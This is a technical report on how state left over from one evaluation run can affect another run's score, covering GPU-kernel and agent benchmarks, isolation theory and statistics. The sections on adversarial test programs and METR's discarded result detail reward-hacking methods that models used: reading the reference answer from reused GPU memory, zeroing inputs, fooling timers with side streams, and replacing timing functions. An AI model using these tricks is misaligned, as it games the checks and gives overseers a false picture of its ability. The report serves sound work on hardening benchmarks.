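# Side channels in evaluation harnesses: how one run can affect another run's score

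## What a harness shares between runs

An evaluation harness is software that tests an AI system or a program the system has written. It sets up each task, starts the agent or program, grades the result and adds up the scores. A run (or trial) is one attempt at a task, or one call to a submitted program that the harness checks or times. A benchmark score can rest on thousands of runs, and readers usually treat each one as separate evidence of what the agent or program can do.

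Booting a machine, downloading a code repository and compiling a program for every run would be slow and expensive, so harnesses often reuse machines, processes, downloads and websites. As a result, some of what one run did is still there when the next begins. Carry-over state is anything left by an earlier run that a later run can read or be affected by. In this report, a side channel is any route outside the task's intended inputs by which one run's state can affect another run's result, whether or not anyone exploits it. A run has a clean start if it begins from a fixed state containing nothing from earlier runs.

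### A GPU-code benchmark, from setup to score

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), and several benchmarks test whether language models can write fast ones. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives models 250 of these tasks. Each task comes with a reference implementation, a trusted PyTorch program whose output defines the correct answer. The model has to write a faster replacement, called the candidate.

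The harness generates random inputs of the right shape, runs the reference implementation on them and collects its output. It then runs the candidate on the same inputs and compares the two outputs. It does this for five sets of inputs. To measure speed, it makes three untimed warm-up calls to each implementation, then times 100 calls and takes the mean. If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the candidate takes 1, the speedup is 2.

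State can persist at every one of these steps. When the reference implementation finishes, the correct answer is in GPU memory. PyTorch's caching allocator keeps freed GPU memory and reuses it without erasing it, so it may give the candidate the memory that holds the answer. Anything the candidate puts in a global variable during a checked call can stay in the process for the timed calls. Repeated calls on the same data also leave some of that data in the L2 cache, a fast on-chip memory that makes repeated access quicker. A timing harness has to keep some state on purpose and discard the rest, because warm-up is meant to keep one-off costs such as compilation out of the measurement.

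*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi et al., 2026) describes a stricter harness from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Before every timed call, the harness overwrites a 256 MB buffer with zeros to push older data out of the L2 cache, and copies the inputs to new addresses. Each submission runs in its own process, and only one runs on a given GPU at a time. Separate processes keep one submission from affecting the next, but they don't isolate the calls within a submission, so it can still save a result during the correctness check and look it up during a timed call. Lin and colleagues saw agents do this, and the harness copies the inputs to new addresses partly to guard against it.

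### An agent benchmark, from setup to score

In an agent benchmark, the thing under test is a language model with tools, acting over many steps, and the state in question can be that of a whole computer. *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on the macOS desktop, has a tidy version of the procedure:

1. The harness launches a fresh container (a sealed-off environment with its own files and processes), in which a virtual machine boots from a base image that all tasks share. The machine writes its changes to a separate layer and leaves the base image alone.
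2. A setup script creates files, opens applications or fills a database, as the task requires.
3. The agent gets its instructions and works until it signals that it has finished or reaches a step limit.
4. The grader, a script with fixed rules, inspects the final state of the machine and returns pass or fail.
5. The harness destroys the container, and the layer with all the changes goes with it.

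Very little survives that last step, but other harnesses keep more, usually for speed. *DDBench* (2026) gives agents bugs to fix in distributed systems, and several models may take the same case in turn. Between runs, the harness reverts the source code but keeps the storage volume that holds it, along with a cache of tools, so that the next agent needs only an incremental rebuild. The reset also moves the repository back to the buggy commit if an agent has moved it. Git normally keeps abandoned commits for a while, so a fix that an earlier agent committed could still be somewhere in the volume. The design allows this, but that isn't evidence that an agent ever found such a fix.

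Websites are harder to restore than files. WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, runs on self-hosted sites that include a shop, a forum and a copy of the code-hosting service GitLab. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026), a study of agents that adapt as they work, ran 108 WebArena tasks in each of three rounds. It restored the sites between rounds because many tasks change a site, and the next round would otherwise inherit the changes. Within a round, each task started with the sites as earlier tasks had left them. For the study's phone tasks, the benchmark restored the device before every task.

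Grading can also leave state behind. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines a benchmark whose grader resets the database, replays the reference solution in it to compute the correct final state, and never restores the agent's version. This does not affect the benchmark's own agent code, which uses only the first score, based on a fingerprint of the agent's database taken before the reset. It did affect the researchers' harness. They built an episode in which the agent changes nothing and says goodbye, and it counted as a database pass on the original code path but not after the repair.

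### Where state survives

The places in the table below recur throughout the evidence on side channels.

| Place | What a run can leave there | What it could carry to a later run |
|---|---|---|
| Process memory | Global variables, altered functions | A finished result, or a broken function |
| GPU memory | Inputs and outputs that the framework freed but did not erase | The correct answer |
| Hardware caches | Recently used data | Faster access to the same data |
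| Files and repositories | Scripts, notes, commits, compiled code | An earlier solution, a quicker build or a damaged setup |
| Databases and web services | Orders, posts, accounts, changed settings | A task that is already done, or one that has become impossible |
| Stored model responses | Replies to earlier requests | An old reply that counts as a new one |
| Agent memory | Saved solutions and summaries | Useful hints or misleading ones |

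Saved model replies are perhaps the least obvious thing that runs share. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can save a model's replies and reuse them to cut costs. According to UK AISI's *Caching* page, two requests count as identical if they match in model name and address, message history, settings, available tools and epoch number, which is the number of the repeat. If users turn off the epoch check, ten repeats of one question could all return the same saved reply, making the model look perfectly consistent. Saved replies last a week by default, and if the provider points a model alias at a new version during that week, the old version's replies can end up counting toward the new version's score. Prompt caching by the provider is less of a concern because the provider saves only the processed prompt, which makes later requests cheaper and faster,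 and the model still writes a new reply.

Agent memory should be listed separately because resetting the files may not clear it. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built a measurement system that controls file resets and memory retention separately, because uncontrolled reuse can expose earlier solutions and make results depend on task order. They also turned off automatic retries for attempts that update a shared memory, since a failed attempt may already have changed the memory and the retry would inherit the change.

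No such list is complete for an agent with wide access. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) adds job queues, credentials, external accounts and anything an agent has posted in public.

### Answers, speed and harm

Carry-over state can give a later run the answer, as when a candidate reads the reference output from reused GPU memory. It can also make the run faster, as when data from the previous call is still in the cache. Speed is the whole score in a kernel benchmark, but in an agent benchmark it matters mainly when there is a time limit.

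State left over from one run can also harm the next. An agent that deletes a product from a shared web shop may make the next agent's task unsolvable, and the failure then looks like a lack of ability. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes software that runs WebArena tasks in an order that respects the dependencies between them, so that one task does not corrupt the site for another. This limits it to two to four tasks in parallel, while the same software can otherwise run up to 20 on a laptop and 50 to 100 on a server.

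Casheekar and Tangirala isolated the harmful case in a small experiment with scripted tool calls and no model. Run A asks a service to change a value and ends as soon as the service acknowledges the request. Run B then sets its own starting value on the same service and passes if that value is still there at scoring. When the service applied A's change after a delay of 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds, the change overwrote B's value in all 150 pairs of runs. With no delay, B's setup overwrote A's change instead, and B passed in all 50 pairs. The problem also disappeared, in all 200 pairs, when the two runs stored their values under separate keys or when the harness waited for A's change to finish before it restored and checked the value. The experiment shows that a reset can come too early, but not how often this happens in real benchmarks, because Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays themselves.

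### Accidents and exploits

All of this can happen without anyone intending it. Recurrent neural networks process a sequence step by step and keep a running summary called the hidden state. Some KernelBench tasks kept that state in an internal buffer between calls, so the result of a call could depend on earlier ones. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* removed the buffers and made the hidden state an explicit input and output. The buffers' effect on later calls was an accident of task design, as was the grader's failure to restore the database.

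An exploited channel is one that a candidate or agent uses to gain something. The route may be the same as in the accidental case. For example, a candidate that does no work can pass if its output lands in memory that still holds the reference answer, whether this happens through a bug or because a model has found that it scores well. Inspecting the harness will reveal the route in both cases, but to tell a bug from an exploit, an analyst has to read the code or, for an agent, the transcript, which is the full record of its messages, tool calls and results.

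### How the term differs from its use in computer security

Security researchers use "side channel" more narrowly. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a *side channel* lets an attacker infer a secret from such things as a program's execution time, its memory use or the power the machine draws. The glossary defines a *covert channel* as one that two cooperating parties use to pass information in a way that breaks the security policy while staying within their access rights. In a *covert storage channel*, one party writes to a location that the other later reads. In a *covert timing channel*, one party varies its use of a resource so that the other observes a change in response time.

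A solution file forgotten in a shared folder counts as a side channel in an evaluation harness, even though it involves no attacker, secret or cooperation. The distinction between storage and timing channels is still useful because a leftover file and a warm cache require different tests.

Two well-known benchmark faults are not side channels because they don't involve another run. One is test answers in the training data. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes benchmark material that enters a model's training or that an agent finds on the web during a task. Either can inflate a score, and wiping the machine between runs would not prevent it. The other fault is an agent tampering with its own grader. Lin and colleagues list submissions that falsified their own results by replacing the function that reports elapsed time. This would become a side channel only if the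 altered function stayed in a shared process and timed the next submission.

### Starting clean

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, advises developers to isolate each trial by starting it from a clean environment. Otherwise, leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make many trials fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. Shared state can also inflate scores, as in some internal evaluations where Anthropic's model Claude gained an advantage from the git history of previous trials. The guide adds that trials that fail because of the same limit, such as scarce memory, are not independent, even if none of them left anything behind.

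The checklist for benchmark developers in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes removing old data and state before each task. In August 2026, Casheekar and Tangirala read the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks. Eight explicitly described a reset or a deliberate decision to keep state, but only three gave explicit evidence that their runs could count as separate. Six did not mention what happens to operations still unfinished when the agent stops.

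## What theory says about runs that are not independent

Two fields studied this problem long before language model benchmarks existed. Security researchers wanted to stop one program on a shared machine from passing information to another, and their work provides a precise condition under which runs do not affect each other. Statisticians wanted to know what happens to an experiment when the treatment of one subject affects the result of another. Their formulas can be used to calculate the error when runs are not independent.

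### Confinement

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else owns. The confinement problem is how to run the program so that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. A program that does its job badly leaves wrong output as evidence, but one that leaks data usually leaves no sign. Benchmark scores have a similar weakness, since a pass that came from an answer left behind by an earlier run looks like any other pass.

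The service can leak data by keeping it until its owner next calls the service, writing it to a file, sending it in a message to another program or encoding it in the bill for its work. On systems that stop one program from writing a file while another is reading it, the service can also signal by opening and closing a file, because its owner can check whether the file is locked. It can also alternate between computing and using the disk, so that a program running at the same time can detect the changes in the machine's speed. Most of these channels also apply to an evaluation harness, where an earlier run takes the place of the service and a later run takes the place of its owner.

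Lampson sorted the routes by which a program can leak information into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill for using the program, and covert channels, which were not meant to carry information. His example of a covert channel was the program's effect on the machine's load, which fits NIST's definition of a covert timing channel.

According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson argued that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seems to reduce performance unreasonably. Harness developers face much the same trade-off. They can delete a folder in moments, but keeping earlier activity out of a timing measurement can mean flushing the cache before every call and running one submission at a time, as NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench does.

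Lampson required a confined program to be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. A GPU candidate that can save a result in a global variable during the correctness check breaks this rule. A confined program may also call only programs that are themselves confined or that the customer trusts. In a harness, this requirement would apply to the database, the package cache and the web shop as well as the agent's own container. Someone then has to find and block every channel in the trusted parts, and Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. The easier alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its amount.

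### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines isolation by what each user sees, which avoids the need to list channels. In its model, users send commands that change a machine's state, and each user sees some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands from any possible sequence of commands leaves what the second group sees unchanged.

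Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes the condition as an equation:

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, v)), a)

Here s₀ is the machine's initial state, α is a sequence of actions, and a is a further action by user v, who then looks at the result. The purge function deletes from α every action by users who must not affect v. The system is secure only if v can never tell the full sequence from the purged one.

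For an evaluation harness, the condition becomes that run B's score must not change when run A is removed or replaced. The removal condition implies the replacement condition, because if B scores the same after agent X as when no agent ran before it, and the same is true for agent Y, then B scores the same after X as after Y. Language models usually sample their replies at random, so an agent's "score" has to mean the probability of each possible score, not the result of a single attempt.

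For example, suppose that a solution file did not exist at the start and that A's commands to create, write, modify or delete it must not interfere with B. Then B must always get the answer that the file doesn't exist, whatever A has done. Goguen and Meseguer call a group isolated if nothing flows into it or out of it. This is the relevant condition when runs share a machine at the same time. In *Proof of Separability*, Rushby (1982) describes users as isolated when none of them can distinguish the shared machine from a private one.

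Goguen and Meseguer's definition covers only the outputs included in the formal model, so it leaves out anything users learn outside the system. A kernel benchmark therefore has to count elapsed time as an output. Otherwise, a warm cache that changes the score would still satisfy the definition. An agent benchmark has to include any outside account or website that a later run can read.

Tests can disprove the condition with one counterexample, but they can't prove it, because it covers every possible sequence of actions. Rushby gives a theorem that makes proof more manageable by reducing the condition to checks on single actions. The analyst first specifies which states of the machine look the same to a given user. States that look the same must produce the same output for that user, and the same action taken in any two of them must lead to states that still look the same. An action by someone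 who must not affect the user must leave the user's view unchanged.

A harness that wipes the machine between runs lets A change anything, so it needs a slightly different guarantee: the reset must make every state A could leave look the same to B. In Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment, the delayed change arrived after the reset and broke this guarantee. Proving the guarantee would also require a full model of the machine and its services, which is hard to write for a harness that includes a browser and a live database.

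Some evaluations deliberately let one run affect another in one way, such as through a notebook that the agent may keep between tasks. Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference can cover some commands and not others, so a harness could still rule out every effect between runs except those made by writing in the notebook.

### Interference between units

In statistics, a unit is whatever receives a treatment, such as a patient or a plot of land. David Cox's 1958 condition, as stated in *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015), is that the observation on one unit does not depend on which treatments the other units received. Farm trials can violate this condition when the treatment on one plot affects its neighbors, so researchers sometimes leave fallow rows between plots. In a benchmark comparison, the run is the unit and the system under test is the treatment. Cox's condition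 then requires that run B's result stay the same if the harness swaps the system in run A, which is very close to noninterference.

*Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens, 2017) studies what an experiment measures when one unit's treatment can affect another unit's outcome. The effect of changing one unit's treatment depends on what the other units received, so there is no single average effect. The paper therefore averages the effect over all the assignments that the experiment's randomization could have produced. If the interference is limited, the usual estimates come close to this average in large samples, although the usual confidence intervals may be wrong.

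This is only partly reassuring for benchmarks, because the average depends on the mix of runs in the experiment. If a harness alternates between a strong and a weak agent on one shared website, it estimates the difference between them on a site that both keep changing. It doesn't estimate how they would differ if each got a clean start, or if one site were used only by the strong agent and another only by the weak one. For all-or-nothing comparisons like the last one, Sävje and colleagues cite a proof that no estimator is guaranteed to converge on the right answer under conditions similar to theirs, however large the experiment.

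### The carry-over effect

William Cochran formally discussed interference from one period to the next in 1939, according to *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025). The best-known setting is the crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments in random order. If the first treatment is still acting when the second begins, the second result reflects both.

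For a benchmark, the carry-over effect of a history h is:

carry-over effect of h = expected score after h − expected score from a clean start

The system and the task are the same in both terms, and h is everything earlier runs did to the shared state. "Expected" means the average over many repeats. The effect is positive if a leftover solution helps the agent and negative if a damaged website hurts it. If runs don't interfere, the effect is zero for every h.

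Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks from a clean start. In 10% of its runs, it finds a solution left by an earlier run and always passes. The other runs succeed at the usual rate, so the expected score is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 40% = 46%. With more runs, the score would converge to 46%, not 40%. The bias equals the share of runs that find a solution multiplied by the agent's failure rate from a clean start, so the same leak raises a weaker agent's score more. An agent that solves 50% of tasks from a clean start would score 55%, which would shrink the gap between the two agents from ten percentage points to nine.

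### Why random order does not remove the bias

If one system always ran first, it would always get the clean machine and the other would get the used one. Random order gives both systems the same chance of each position. But each system's average score still equals its score on a clean machine plus its average carry-over effect, and subtracting one average from the other cancels the carry-over only if it is the same for both.

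Suppose system X solves 60% of tasks from a clean start and system Y solves 30%. X leaves behind useful files that raise Y's success rate to 42% when Y runs second, while Y leaves nothing that helps X. If the order is random, Y runs second half the time and averages 36%, so the measured gap is 24 points instead of 30. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in medical trials. When a placebo follows an active drug that is still working, the placebo looks effective and the trial understates the drug's benefit.

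Carefully chosen orders can help an analyst separate the two effects. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to construct sequences for estimating the effect of earlier treatments and adjusting for it. *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* defines a design as balanced for first-order carry-over if each treatment comes immediately before every other treatment equally often. With four systems, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB meet this condition.

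First-order balance accounts only for effects from the immediately preceding run. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) uses "order" to mean how long a treatment continues to affect the outcome, and the best design depends on it. A warm cache might affect one call, while a commit in a shared repository could affect runs for as long as the repository exists.

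Medical researchers often wait between treatments until the effects of the first have gone, a gap called a washout period. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) analyzes a related setting, in which an experimenter repeatedly switches a treatment on and off for a whole system and the carry-over from earlier periods fades at a steady rate. Under the standard design, cutting the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times if there were no carry-over. Excluding the data from a burn-in period just after each switch avoids most of this extra data requirement.

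Waiting removes the effect of a drug that the body clears, or of cached data that newer data replace, but it doesn't remove a file. Li and colleagues call the crossover design inappropriate when the first treatment changes the patient permanently, as a vaccine does, and a saved solution is more like a vaccine than a drug. They also warn against testing for carry-over and keeping only the first-period data if the test finds it, because doing so biases the estimate. Medical practice has often fallen short of the theory, too. Of the 83 glaucoma trials that Li and colleagues reviewed, 34 used a washout period and 14 tried to deal with carry-over in the analysis.

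### Error bars that are too narrow

Shared state can also make a score less certain than it looks, even if the average is right. If 500 runs are spread over 50 machines, ten on each, and some machines have a fault while others have a useful file, runs on the same machine tend to pass or fail together. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if runs on the same machine are no more alike than runs on different machines, and 1 if they always agree.

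The standard correction, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to AI tests, is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of runs in a group. With ten runs per machine and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 500 runs then carry about as much information as 500 / 2.8 ≈ 179 independent ones. At a 50% pass rate, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points instead of 2.2, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points either way instead of 4.

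Each run added to the same machines raises the effective number of runs by less than the one before. With this correlation, 50 machines can never give more than 250 effective runs, however many runs the harness puts on each. Spreading the original 500 runs over 100 machines would raise the effective number from 179 to 278.

The effective number is an approximation. For more exact work, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends a beta-binomial model, which allows the success rate to vary between groups. The correlation can also be negative. If a shop account holds a single coupon that every task needs, one run's success makes the next run fail, and the usual error bars could be too wide.

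Correlation between runs can distort conclusions as well as error bars. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examines what repeated runs can show about whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task. According to the paper, independence most plausibly fails when runs are launched together in a batch, because they may share infrastructure. If the success rate doesn't drift from run to run, positive correlation biases the estimate toward a rising risk. Comparing runs from different batches removes the bias caused by correlation within a batch.

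### Repeated attempts at one task

Some benchmarks report pass@k, which Anthropic's guide defines as the likelihood that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. A related measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. Calculating either from the success rate of a single attempt usually means assuming the attempts are independent.

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time fails three independent attempts with probability 0.7³ = 34.3%, so its pass@3 is 65.7%. Suppose instead that the files from a failed attempt stay in place, and each retry succeeds half the time because the agent can see what it tried before. All three attempts then fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 17.5%, and pass@3 rises to 82.5%. With independent attempts, an agent would need a success rate of about 44% per attempt to match that.

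The 82.5% figure may be right for a product that lets users retry in the same folder, but it is misleading as a measure of three fresh attempts or when compared with another agent's score from clean starts.

Dependence can also lower pass@k. Suppose every attempt fails on half the machines, which are broken, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time on the others. Its average is still 30%. If all three attempts at a task use the same machine, pass@3 falls to 46.8%, because retrying on a broken machine is useless. But pass^3 rises from 2.7% to 10.8%, so the agent looks more consistent than you would expect from its average.

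### What has to be measured

The one-in-ten leak, the correlation of 0.2 and the 50% retry rate are only illustrations. Theory can predict the score error that would result from such values, but not how often or by how much real harnesses break the independence condition. Finding that out takes evidence from actual systems, such as audits that rerun a benchmark under changed conditions.

Published correlations vary, and the available figures don't separate the effect of leftover state from other causes. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents that program in a game engine, has 84 core tasks built on 11 shared scene files. The correlation between pass rates for tasks in the same scene averaged almost exactly zero across 13 models, for a design effect of 1.00. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of autonomous agents, found correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 between sessions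 in the same code repository on three measures of the agents' conduct. Correlations of that size would give design effects of about 1.7 to 2.4 for groups of ten sessions. But sessions in one repository can resemble each other because they involve the same code, even if no session sees what another left behind.

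## Test programs that expose leftover outputs and altered inputs

To look for counterexamples to noninterference, developers of GPU-code benchmarks have written small test programs that deserve no credit and that a sound harness will reject. The best-documented ones either reuse memory in which the reference implementation has already written the right answer or alter the inputs before the reference reads them.

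### How a candidate can inherit the answer

Take a task that multiplies two square matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The product contains 16,777,216 numbers. In the common FP32 format each number takes four bytes, so the output fills 67,108,864 bytes, or 64 MiB. A candidate that computes nothing can pass as follows:

1. The harness runs the reference, which writes the correct product into a 64 MiB block of GPU memory.
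2. The harness copies the product to the computer's main memory for later comparison and releases the GPU copy.
3. PyTorch's caching allocator marks the block as free but does not erase it.
4. The candidate calls `torch.empty`, which reserves memory without setting its contents, and requests space for a 4,096 by 4,096 output.
5. The allocator hands over the block it has just got back.
6. The candidate returns the block untouched, and the harness finds a perfect match.

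This sequence works because the harness releases the GPU copy too soon. The allocator never hands out a block that is still in use, so the sequence fails if the harness holds the reference output until after the comparison. But a developer could easily add the early release in a later change to save memory. The answer can also leak if the harness runs the reference once for timing, discards the output and then gives the candidate the same inputs.

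A candidate that does nothing can score a large speedup. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives 3.81 milliseconds as the reference time for KernelBench's square matrix multiplication on an H100, a data center GPU. If an empty call takes 0.01 milliseconds, the candidate's speedup is 381.

Fresh random inputs for every trial don't help here, although they are a good defense against memorized answers. The reference computes a new answer for each set of inputs just before the candidate runs, so the leftover answer is always correct.

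For this to happen, the candidate must also run in the same process as the reference and get its memory from the same allocator. It must use the same stream (a queue of GPU operations), because the allocator keeps separate free blocks for each stream. Nothing else can take or overwrite the block before the candidate receives it. In the matrix example, the two inputs are also 64 MiB each, so the candidate might receive a discarded input instead of the answer, and fail.

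A candidate with an ordinary bug can also benefit. Suppose it leaves the last 32 rows of the product unwritten. If the block held unrelated data, those rows would be wrong and the candidate would fail. The inherited block already holds the right numbers there, so the candidate passes and the bug goes undetected.

A leftover copy of the reference's output always matches the reference to the last bit. A genuine rewrite rarely does, because programs that add the same numbers in a different order usually round differently. An exact match is still only a reason to read the code, since a candidate that calls the same library routine as the reference may also match exactly.

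### How a candidate can change the question

A candidate can affect the reference's run by altering the inputs they share. Suppose both use the same two matrices in memory and the candidate runs first. It overwrites both matrices with zeros and returns a matrix of zeros. The reference then multiplies the zeroed matrices instead of the originals, also gets zeros, and the harness records a match.

Honest candidates sometimes change their inputs too, because writing a result over the original data saves memory. If the task is to add 1 to every number, such a candidate returns *x* + 1. The reference then starts from *x* + 1 and gets *x* + 2, so the harness rejects a correct candidate. If the task is to replace negative numbers with zero, the candidate passes because doing it twice gives the same result.

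The order in which the two programs run decides which route is open:

| Order | Leftover output | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference first | Open if the harness frees the answer before the candidate requests memory | Too late to affect this comparison |
| Candidate first | No answer to inherit, unless the reference has already run on these inputs | Open if both programs use the same copy of the inputs |

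Running the candidate first therefore prevents it from reusing the reference's leftover output, but may let it alter the inputs before the reference runs. KernelBench's original procedure runs the reference first, so zeroing the inputs would come too late to affect the comparison in that trial. A test for it is still worth having, since somebody could reverse the order in a later version or a modified copy of the harness.

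### KernelBench's adversarial tests

Pull request 82 to the KernelBench repository added both tricks to the benchmark's tests, along with a program that fools the timer. According to KernelBench's *Evaluation*, a guide that came with the change, the programs contain examples of reward hacking that the developers had seen from language models. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task.

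All three tests use the matrix multiplication task and run a program through the normal evaluation function with five correctness trials. One program allocates memory for the result and never writes to it. Another sets the inputs to zero and returns zeros. These two tests pass only if the harness marks the program incorrect.

The timing program multiplies the matrices, but on its own stream, so a timer that waits only for the default stream stops while the multiplication is still running. The program never closes its stream, because closing it would make the harness wait for the work to finish. Each call leaves a stream and a library handle behind, so the developers limit the test to ten timed calls to keep the GPU from running out of memory.

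For this program, the test requires the harness to flag an excessive speedup (by default, more than ten times the reference's speed). The flag adds a warning to the result but doesn't change the correctness verdict. It also works poorly on very short tasks. KernelBench's original test of ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, took 0.013 milliseconds. If an empty call takes 0.005 milliseconds, doing nothing gives a speedup of only 2.6 times, which looks plausible. The Stanford lab later enlarged the task so that the reference takes 6.97 milliseconds, which would make the same empty call appear about 1,400 times as fast.

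If one of these tests fails, the route exists in that version of the harness. A pass is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the harness rejected one program on one task after one particular sequence of memory requests. According to the comments in the leftover-output test, the allocator only "might" return the block containing the answer. If it returns a different block, the harness can reject the program by luck. A stronger test would first confirm that the program had received the reference's old memory address.

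A unit test also can't show how often models use a route. The Stanford lab says do-nothing kernels that reuse memory are among the common patterns it has seen, but it gives no count. In a later version of the guide, KernelBench's developers say they do not inspect or validate other people's kernels and reported results, so a published KernelBench score doesn't imply that anyone checked its harness for these faults.

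### Remedies for leftover outputs

The simplest remedy is to keep the reference output allocated until the comparison is over. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, a study of agents that repeatedly revise their own code. Its tests include 50 KernelBench tasks. In the matrix example, this remedy ties up 64 MiB of GPU memory for slightly longer, which is a small amount on a modern data center GPU.

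This protects only the final output, but other copies of the answer may exist. Some original KernelBench tasks had normalization steps whose second pass had no effect, according to the Stanford lab. If such a pass came last, the previous step's result would hold the same values as the final output, and PyTorch could free that earlier result while the harness kept the final output.

A harness can also fill free memory with NaN ("not a number") before the candidate runs. It requests a block the size of the output, overwrites it and releases it. If a do-nothing candidate then receives that block for its output, it fails the comparison. This takes more care than keeping one output allocated, because the harness has to cover every free block that the candidate might receive.

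Zero would be a poor filler. Tam and colleagues excluded three KernelBench tasks because their correct outputs were zero or too close to zero for the check to distinguish. In one of them, the reference reduces each row to a single number and then subtracts the mean, which is that same number, leaving zero. A candidate that returned a block of zeros would pass without reusing any leftover output.

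Filling the output with invalid values before every timed call would also catch a related fault, provided the harness checks the output afterwards. Lin and colleagues found a candidate that used a CUDA graph, a recording of GPU operations that a program can replay with little overhead. The candidate's kernel ran during recording and filled the output buffer with correct results, but a mistake with streams kept the kernel out of the graph. The timed replays therefore did no work, and the correct results were still in the buffer.

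### Remedies for altered inputs

If the reference and the candidate get separate copies of the inputs, neither can affect the other's result by altering them, whichever runs first. In the matrix example, a second copy of both inputs takes another 128 MiB. The harness should keep the original where the candidate can't access it and make a new copy for each call, so that the candidate can't alter the inputs for its own later calls.

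Tam and colleagues instead reject candidates that modify their inputs, which they check for before compilation by analyzing the structure of the Python code. But a Python parser treats embedded CUDA code as a string, so it can't by itself detect a write inside the GPU kernel. A separate copy of the inputs protects the reference even if the write goes undetected.

Besides altering inputs, a candidate can affect the reference by changing PyTorch settings that apply to the whole process. One of these settings allows faster, less precise matrix multiplication. By turning it off, a candidate could slow the reference and so raise its own speedup. Tam and colleagues' harness records these settings, restores the required values before timing the reference, and rejects candidates that change prohibited settings.

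PyGPUBench, a timing library designed for submissions that may try to cheat, also hides the inputs until just before the timed call. It generates them in advance, moves them to GPU memory that PyTorch doesn't track, and then copies them back. The copy leaves the inputs in the L2 cache, so the library has to clear the cache before launching the candidate. This creates a short gap in which the candidate could start work early on another stream.

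PyGPUBench makes an early start useless by putting wrong values in under 1% of the input positions and correcting them only after clearing the cache. Once the candidate finishes, the checking program immediately checks parts of the output in random order, so a candidate that is still writing on another stream can't predict which parts it has time to finish.

The candidate still shares an address space with the timing code, so a sophisticated program could tamper with that code. PyGPUBench's developers accept this risk because the timing events they use for very short kernels must be in the same process as the kernel. They think a reward-hacking model is unlikely to write the necessary low-level exploit, but this assumption gets weaker as models improve at finding software vulnerabilities.

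Another approach is to test the kernel inside the software that will use it. *RealisticTritonBench*, a benchmark from August 2026, runs kernels inside complete AI frameworks. According to the paper, later computations use each output immediately, over thousands of calls, so a stale result soon makes the whole model inaccurate. The kernel is also less likely to inherit an answer if no reference implementation computes the same result just before each call.

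### References that kept state between calls

The reference implementation can carry state between calls, as KernelBench's recurrent networks did with their hidden state. For example, a reference that keeps a running total from zero returns 3 the first time it receives 3 and 6 the second time. If the harness makes one warm-up call with 3 to the reference and none to an equivalent candidate, the next call with 3 returns 6 from the reference and 3 from the candidate, so the candidate fails the comparison even though it is correct.

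The fix is to pass the previous total as an input. Given 0 and 3, the program returns 3 no matter what happened before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made this change to the recurrent tasks in its own copy of KernelBench in February 2025. The Stanford lab's v0.1 release later made the same change to all the recurrent tasks. This fixes the reference, but a candidate could still store answers itself.

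### METR's discarded result

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, from February 14, 2025, contains an early public report of a model's solution that appeared to take the correct answer from leftover memory. METR had built an agent that tried each task up to 300 times and kept the fastest correct solution. Staff inspected solutions by hand and removed one result that was "way too fast". They believed it was fast because `torch.empty` had returned the memory holding the reference's correct output. METR does not describe an experiment to confirm this.

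These faults matter more when the harness keeps the best of many attempts. At 300 attempts per task, one model would make about 66,000 attempts on METR's 219 tasks. If even one attempt at a task picks up a leftover answer, it will run faster than every genuine solution, and its running time will become the model's score on that task.

METR averages speedups with the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. This limits how much one false speedup can change the overall result. If a false speedup of 1,000 replaced a true speedup of 2 on one of 219 tasks, METR's best overall result of 2.01 would rise to about 2.07. The same replacement would add almost 4.6 to an ordinary average.

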